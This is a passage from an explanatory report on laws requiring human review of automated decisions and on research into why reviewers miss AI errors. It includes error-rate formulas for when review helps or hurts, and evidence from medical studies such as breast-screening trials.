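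The Act also lets a person request meaningful human review, but only after a covered tool has contributed to a refusal or a materially worse offer. The deployer must provide the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the tool's limits and not default to its output. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reported that the August draft of the rules also called for an independent reviewer. Where feasible, this would be someone other than the original decision-maker or her subordinates, who might be reluctant to contradict her. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer ten days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and they bar the use of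 AI in the review.

It is unclear how strictly the state will enforce all this. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, and until 2030 he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem if a fix is possible. His department said in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this promise is not binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, or failing that a grace period or staged dates. The AI company xAI also sued to challenge the 2024 law. The National Law Review reported that a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI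 and the attorney general. Staney wrote on 3 December that the suspension would last until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the new rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

### One job application under each test

Suppose a company buys software that scores 400 job applicants from 0 to 100, and one applicant gets 52. In one version, the recruiter rejects everyone below 60 without opening their files. In the other, she spends ten minutes on each file. She reads this applicant's CV and work sample, sees the score of 52, and rejects the applicant based on all three.

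| Law | Rejects everyone below 60 unread | Reads each file and sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from 2 December 2027) | High-risk, so the company must assign competent oversight | The same |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably outside Article 22 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, but usually lawful with safeguards | Probably outside these rules |
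| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Presumed covered, but the company can rebut this with evidence |

The company might defend the unread rejections under the GDPR by arguing that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines accept that it may be necessary for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument is harder to make for 400 applications, which one recruiter could read in about 67 hours at ten minutes each. Even if the argument succeeded, the applicant could demand that a person intervene. In Colorado, she would receive an explanation of the software's role within 30 days and could ask for a human review.

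The software's vendor may also have obligations. SCHUFA was about credit, but the Court's reasoning covers a score that someone else draws on strongly when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A score that determines who gets an employment contract looks much like a credit score that determines who gets a loan. The vendor is much less likely to have these obligations if the recruiter really treats the score as one consideration among several.

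Of the four laws, only Colorado's presumes that the score influenced the recruiter who reads every file. If she kept no notes, the company might fail to rebut the presumption even though her review was real. The company could avoid the problem by hiding the score until she had recorded her decision, because the presumption applies only if someone sees the score before or during the decision. This would not help if the software had already chosen which files reached her, since its ranking would have affected the outcome before she began. Hiding the score also would not change the system's high-risk status under the AI Act.

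### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A law that exempts decisions involving a human gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, and lawyers sometimes recommend this openly. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Littler, an employment law firm, points out that employers can take their tools out of these rules "entirely" by meeting these requirements, but adds that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

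That advice is fine if the reviewer actually reviews the decisions. Lawmakers may well want companies to involve people, and exempting those that do is one way to encourage it. But a rubber-stamping reviewer costs far less than a careful one, and a rejected applicant can't tell which kind handled her application. If the company wrongly claims the exemption, she may never receive the notice that would have prompted her to complain.

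The legal tests differ in how easily a nominal reviewer could pass them. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for objective signs of meaningful involvement, such as authority to review relevant information, consider additional factors and reject a recommendation. A reviewer who approves every output in two seconds may have all of these powers. Colorado's adopted rules also call for evidence that the reviewer looked at other information and had time to do so, which is harder to fake. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal likewise wanted Uber to show what its employees had contributed. The SCHUFA ruling makes it riskier to put a token reviewer at the end of a process, because the score itself may count as the decision. The problem largely doesn't arise under the AI Act, because a company gains no exemption by adding a reviewer, but the company must still decide whether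 its reviewer is good enough.

Requirements for evidence also create an incentive to produce paperwork. In Colorado, it can help an employer to prove that it made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output. A reviewer who never disagrees is certainly suspicious, but the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. If a system that gives yes-or-no answers errs in 5% of cases, a careful reviewer who overrides 60% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones will override 4.9% of all cases and reduce the error rate to 3.9%. If another reviewer overrode 4.9% of cases at random, perhaps to create a record of independence, the override rate would be the same but the error rate would rise to about 9.4%. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone would have to check whether the overrides were correct, and none of these tests of involvement requires that.

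## Why do reviewers miss an AI system's mistakes?

A reviewer can have the authority, training and time the law requires and still approve a wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces automation bias to technical, psychological, social and organisational causes, only some of which a system's maker controls. Psychologists have studied several reasons for missed errors separately, often using simple visual tasks where the researcher knows the right answer.

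### An answer already on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, studied a similar effect in people looking for a T with a centred crossbar among shapes with off-centre crossbars. Participants working alone found about 74% of the targets. A second group saw boxes around suspected targets. The researchers told this group that a machine learning model had drawn the boxes, but they had placed the boxes themselves to control the errors. When the boxes missed a target, the second group found it less often than people working alone did. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the second group came from a pool of workers with a record of good results.

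Participants who overestimated the model's accuracy did worst. When the boxes were wrong half the time, they answered correctly on 67% of the images with errors, compared with 85% for participants who judged its accuracy correctly. Only about 35 people saw this version, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

Seeing a recent language model's answers also seems to make people more likely to miss its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They used the most common answer from each panel of three people. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, panels without help were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw three answers from the model, with a short reason for each, were right 20.6% of the time.

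Shi and colleagues shuffled the three answers and hid the model's confidence, so simple deference to its top-ranked answer can't fully explain this drop. Even so, when the top-ranked answer was wrong and another of the three was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been persuasive. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't prove that seeing the answers caused the drop.

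People who follow bad advice may also be pleased with it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment with biased AI advice in which participants who accepted the advice more freely made more errors and rated it as more helpful. A hospital therefore can't learn how well its doctors check a tool by asking whether they like it.

### Fading attention

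The classic experiment on attention is Norman Mackworth's clock test, which he published in 1948 after studying British radar operators in the Second World War. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double jump that the participant had to report. Sessions typically lasted two hours, but people began to miss noticeably more double jumps after about half an hour. Bainbridge's warning about the limits of monitoring reflects research of this kind.

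Mackworth's result applies more directly to an operator than to a reviewer, because the double jump was over in an instant, while a loan file stays on the screen until someone closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical screening, where the reader decides when to move on to the next image.

A reviewer's mind can wander while a file is open. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a coloured T. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate and took longer to decide that a display had no target, so a long time spent on a file doesn't show that the reviewer was paying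 attention.

### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with road hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

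A reviewer of an accurate AI system is in much the same position, since the errors she is looking for are rare. Matzen and colleagues tested this by varying how often their boxes were right. Some errors were easy to spot because participants only had to look inside the box to see that the shape was not a T. Participants caught nearly all of these when the boxes were right 50% of the time, but significantly fewer when the boxes were right 95% of the time. However, each participant in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and a larger follow-up with accuracies of 70% to 90% found only a non-significant trend in the same direction. The evidence that people miss rare targets more often is much stronger than the evidence for how large this effect is when the targets are AI errors.

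Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated Wolfe's experiment with tools as the targets, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When 2% of displays contained a tool, participants missed 31% of the tools. A second group could press a key to reverse their previous answer, which reduced their misses from 27% to 10%. These people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. In the majority of their analyses, Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the effect to mind wandering, although they relied on people's own reports of what they were thinking about.

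Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray rather than under three seconds. They cited a 2003 study that found that the rarity of targets had no significant effect on how accurately people read medical images. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more when targets were rare, so expertise doesn't seem to protect completely against the effect.

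The rarity of each type of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI system that errs in 5% of cases may make dozens of kinds of error, each extremely rare. Its reviewers might become good at catching the more common ones and almost never catch the others.

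Adding reviewers may not solve this problem, because the rarity of mistakes affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes people labelling datasets in which between 10% and 90% of the items were targets. They missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of error. But in one study, when only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling more people's answers made the result worse. For example, if each of three people independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote misses about 57%.

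### Too little time

The longer a reviewer looks for an error, the more likely she is to find it, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a formula from search theory. If finding an error takes *T* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

1 − exp(−*t*/*T*).

Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error. With two minutes per case, the reviewer will find 33% of the errors, with five minutes 63%, and with ten minutes 86%. An organisation that cuts review from ten minutes to five halves the labour but nearly triples the number of missed errors. These figures assume that the reviewer searches at a steady rate with no idea where to look, so someone who knows the system's usual weak points should do better.

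The experimental evidence on haste is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff let participants work at their own pace and found that the answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those leading up to a successful detection. This suggests that people miss targets when they hurry. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people did not find more rare targets when Wolfe's group forced them to slow down. Extra time may help only if people use it to search. Review times that an employer might record for Colorado's rules could show that a review was too quick, but not that a longer one was careful.

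People may also choose to spend less time checking a system they trust. In Lijo's model, this is sensible if the trust is justified, because there are fewer errors to find. A worker who wrongly believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does may save about 12 minutes per task but cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has to deal with the extra errors. That figure assumes an average error takes five minutes to find. Lijo tested the idea only on an AI reviewer. When told an error rate ten times too low, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

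### Nothing to check the answer against

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time needs some way to tell that an answer is wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. For the hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI.

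Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The evidence available to them could explain this. Someone can compare a bird's beak with the AI's label, but a well-written fake review may contain no sign that it is fake. The reviewer then has to guess which of the AI's answers are wrong, and she will sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

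*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) takes up a related criticism that Hullman, Kale and Hartline make of the research itself. In many experiments, even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information provided. Blaming such failures on human bias is unfair, but an employer who gives reviewers equally little information should expect the same failures.

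People can still add something that a second AI model would not. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people working alone overlapped less with those of Claude Sonnet or Gemini (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' errors overlapped with each other (0.60). Accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0% if someone could always pick the right answer whenever either people or Sonnet had it, but no one knows in advance which answer is right.

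### How accurate can the AI be before review does harm?

All of these mechanisms affect *c*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, or *f*, the share of right outputs that she spoils. As before, review turns the AI's error rate *e* into *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so it reduces errors only if

*e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*).

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's wrong outputs and spoils 2% of its right ones reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases (0.02/0.42). If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she lowers the error rate to 7.8%. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, she raises the rate to about 3.2%, because she removes 0.8 errors per hundred cases and adds almost 2. With a perfect system, she would raise it from zero to 2%. A reviewer who was useful when a company first bought its software may therefore add errors after an upgrade makes the software more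 accurate, even if she works the same way as before.

A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones will override both at the same rate. Then *c* equals *f* and the threshold is 50%, so she can improve a system only if it is wrong more than half the time.

In practice, a better system also makes its reviewers miss a larger share of errors, because the errors are rarer. Review can still help, because people also raise fewer false alarms when errors are rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, participants who could not correct their answers raised false alarms on 0.70% of the displays without a tool when tools were common, but on only 0.06% when tools were rare. If the tools were AI errors, these participants would reduce an error rate of 2% to about 0.7%, despite missing 31% of the errors. But a hammer is unmistakable once someone has seen it. Reviewers who judge whether an applicant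 can repay a loan probably change many more right answers to wrong ones.

Shi and colleagues' results show how *c* and *f* can move together. The table treats the human panel's answer as final and derives the other values from the study's percentages. "Three answers" means people saw Claude Sonnet's three candidate answers. "Partly completed" means Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about.

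| AI and form of help | AI error rate (*e*) | Corrected (*c*) | Spoiled (*f*) | Threshold | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 34.7% | 36.7% | 23.7% | 39% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet, three answers | 34.7% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 44% | 38.3% |
| Gemini, no help | 36.6% | 36.2% | 22.4% | 38% | 37.5% |
| Gemini, partly completed | 36.6% | 21.8% | 10.9% | 33% | 35.5% |

With both kinds of help, people corrected fewer AI errors but also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The last row is the only one where the second effect outweighed the first by enough to beat the AI alone, and the margin was about one percentage point. That arrangement would have looked like one of the worst to someone who measured only how many AI errors people caught.

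To use the formula, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the true answer may be hard or impossible to establish for many decisions that people oversee. A bank can learn whether a borrower repaid, but not whether an applicant it refused would have.

### When some errors are worse than others

The threshold changes if an AI error left in place does more harm than a right output spoiled. Suppose it does *w* times as much. Review then reduces total harm if

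*e* > *f*/(*wc* + *f*).

With *c* at 40%, *f* at 2% and *w* at 10, the threshold falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. For a system that errs in 2% of cases, review still raises the number of errors per hundred cases from 2 to about 3.2. But if spoiling a right output counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 20 units to 14. At that error rate, review reduces total harm whenever *w* is above 2.45.

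Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth involving people who prevent a few disastrous errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. The argument depends on which errors the reviewer prevents and which she adds, and a single weight for how bad some errors are can hide this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. The AI misses 5 bleeds and falsely flags 15 healthy patients, so it errs in 2% of cases. For scans with and without bleeding alike, a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. She finds 2 of the missed bleeds but dismisses about 2 that the AI had caught. The number of missed bleeds hardly changes, while false alarms rise from 15 to about 27. This review does more harm than good even if a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

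A reviewer who added her own flags but never dismissed the AI's would reduce missed bleeds from 5 to 3 and raise false alarms to about 33. With each missed bleed still given a weight of ten, total harm would fall slightly, from 65 units to 63. The case for review below the ordinary threshold is therefore strongest when reviewers are good at preventing the worst errors and most of their own mistakes do little harm.

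Review also takes time that could go to other work. Lijo calculates an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, but ten hours to deal with if nobody finds it. If the output contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves as much time as it takes only if at least 0.85% of outputs contain errors. If an undetected error took a hundred hours to deal with instead, the threshold would be about 0.08%.

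### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People and AI together performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.23).

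The right comparison depends on the alternative to review. A hospital that can't legally let software diagnose patients by itself should compare doctors who use the software with doctors who don't. An insurer that could legally automate a decision should also compare reviewers who use the software with the software alone. The average result is encouraging for the first comparison but discouraging for the second.

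Results varied widely around these averages. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), as with the birds, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), as with the hotel reviews. Combinations also did worse when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) than when they created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19, though not statistically significant). Most uses that require review involve choosing, for example between granting and refusing a loan. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments resemble review in that respect. But many of the participants were students or online workers, and most experiments measured overall accuracy without giving extra weight to the worst errors.

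These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but newer research has found a similar average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The AI agents may also have made mistakes in selecting papers or copying numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a different company's model checked another 30.

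Berger and colleagues think the 2024 analysis was too pessimistic about what people could achieve. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical participant completed 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. People who received explanations from the AI but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). The estimate for people who received both was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it came from 24 results and the range of plausible values included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could account for the pattern.

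This criticism applies to workplaces as much as to laboratories. A radiologist may learn from later scans that she was wrong to dismiss the AI's flag, but a recruiter almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. If reviewers need feedback to learn when to trust the AI, the pessimistic results may be a fair guide to hiring even if they underestimate how well people could review AI elsewhere.

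People don't always worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly by itself, which beat the average person, but people working with it did better still. The pattern of their final answers did not fit pure copying. They worked on the problems with the model, whereas a reviewer often sees only a finished answer.

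## Does a clinician's review make medical AI safer?

Researchers can measure the value of review better in medicine than in hiring or lending, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the doctor or the AI was right. Their results seem to conflict. In experiments, doctors follow the AI's advice when it is bad, ignore it when it is good, and often end up less accurate than the AI alone. In breast-screening clinics, radiologists who work with AI find more cancers than those who work without it.

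### Following wrong advice

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what happens to the patient next. The radiologists also saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

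This experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but not how often it happens in hospitals. The AI was simulated, it was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Only five of the radiologists were in the very experienced group. The researchers also acknowledged that they did not test radiologists without the AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

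*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish experiment in which 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed each of 21 eardrum images alone and then again with advice from an invented AI. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images where the advice was right, and fell from 41% to 25% on the three where it was wrong. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 16 points, and most of the 58-point gap in accuracy between the two groups of images when they had the AI's advice had other causes.

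Experience seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. In the Swedish experiment, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years of experience from 56% to 36%, and that of students from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors were more accurate with and without the wrong advice, but their accuracy fell by about as much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* found a clearer benefit. Its nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without the marks.

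An AI can also mislead a doctor by failing to mark a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which mammogram readers looked less often, and for less time, at cancers the AI had missed. Their median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, notes that the experiment had only ten readers, from Britain's National Health Service, and 60 examinations chosen to include many AI errors.

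Doctors may be as vulnerable to bad advice from people as to bad advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. If so, part of what researchers call automation bias is a general difficulty in judging advice, which doctors would still have if a colleague replaced the AI.

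### Flawed advice from a language model

Language models give doctors a diagnosis with reasons, which might make an error easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group received the model's original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

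Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. This difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

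The training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with advice that was wrong half the time than they would have with no advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with a newer model, again placed errors in three of six recommendations. It showed some of its 72 physicians the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Over-reliance therefore depends partly on what the screen shows. However, the researchers planted these errors, and other models may be worse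 at detecting mistakes that a model makes on its own.

### Ignoring right advice

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports an experiment with 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years' experience. They used a slider to judge whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then change their own. They were told that the AI was about 80% accurate.

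With the AI's advice, the dermatologists' average accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right on 79% of the lesions. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. They were much better at resisting bad advice, keeping their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

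The scoring somewhat exaggerates the dermatologists' stubbornness. Küper counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist could move towards the AI's correct answer without getting credit for it. The dermatologists also didn't learn how they had done until the end, so they couldn't discover along the way that the AI was more accurate than they were. The order may matter too, because they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw the AI's suggestion first.

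The same clinicians can both accept wrong AI recommendations and reject right ones. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, although on average they trusted the wrong ones less. The researchers did not check the participants' credentials, and they counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

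The table compares these results using the quantities from earlier sections. Most values follow from the published results by simple arithmetic.

| Reviewers | AI error rate (*e*) | Right despite wrong advice (*c*) | Wrong despite right advice (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
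| Hedman and colleagues | 14% | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| Küper | 21% | 44% | 30% | 35% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16% | 34% |

In three of the five rows, the reviewers made more errors than the AI they were checking. The very experienced radiologists made only slightly fewer errors than their AI. The nurses and physicians in the last row made far fewer errors than theirs, but that AI was wrong more than half the time, so even accepting or rejecting its advice at random would have helped slightly.

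Researchers chose these error rates, so the table is better evidence about the reviewers than about real medical AI. It also counts every wrong override as a final error. In practice, a nurse who rejects a correct recommendation might ask a colleague or order a test, and then reach the right answer. The result would be a short delay and extra expense rather than a wrong treatment.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

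The largest randomised test of AI in breast screening is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is standard in Sweden.

In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. A radiologist read every examination, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

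This arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%, mostly as a direct result of the sorting rule. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review article, says that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so a hundred examinations needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, an increase of 29%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so radiologists with AI found more cancers without recalling a larger share of healthy women for tests.

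The main question was how many cancers screening had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard double reading group (1.76 per 1,000). Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large or of the more aggressive types.

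Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

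The stronger result is that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Combined with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is about 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them sooner may have helped. Some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives an optimistic assessment because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

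Results from other countries are similar. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and similar recall rates. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Neither study was randomised, so they provide weaker evidence than MASAI.

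MASAI is good evidence that, for most women, one radiologist using AI can replace two working without it. It can't show how much the radiologist contributed, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone.

### What does the doctor add?

A 2023 Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to answering that question. Two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare what different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. AI alone found about 245, roughly 2% fewer than the two radiologists, which met the researchers' standard for being no worse.

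On these figures, a radiologist and the AI together found about 16 more cancers than the AI alone among more than 55,000 women. The gain is small per woman screened but important for those 16. The comparison also understates the radiologists' contribution, because "AI alone" describes only the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists discussed examinations above the AI's risk threshold at a consensus conference. The study therefore suggests that software might be used to select mammograms for closer review, but not that it could be used to decide which women to recall.

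Adding a doctor has sometimes seemed to make a language model perform worse. For a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

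Someone had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is much of a doctor's work, so the trial does not show that the hospital should do without physicians. The trial also tested access to a chatbot rather than review of a finished answer. Some physicians may have asked the chatbot poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test either explanation.

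Later research is somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors receive training or the model is built into their workflow. But models have improved since GPT-4, and a doctor whose review doesn't make GPT-4's answers more accurate may make a newer model's answers less accurate.

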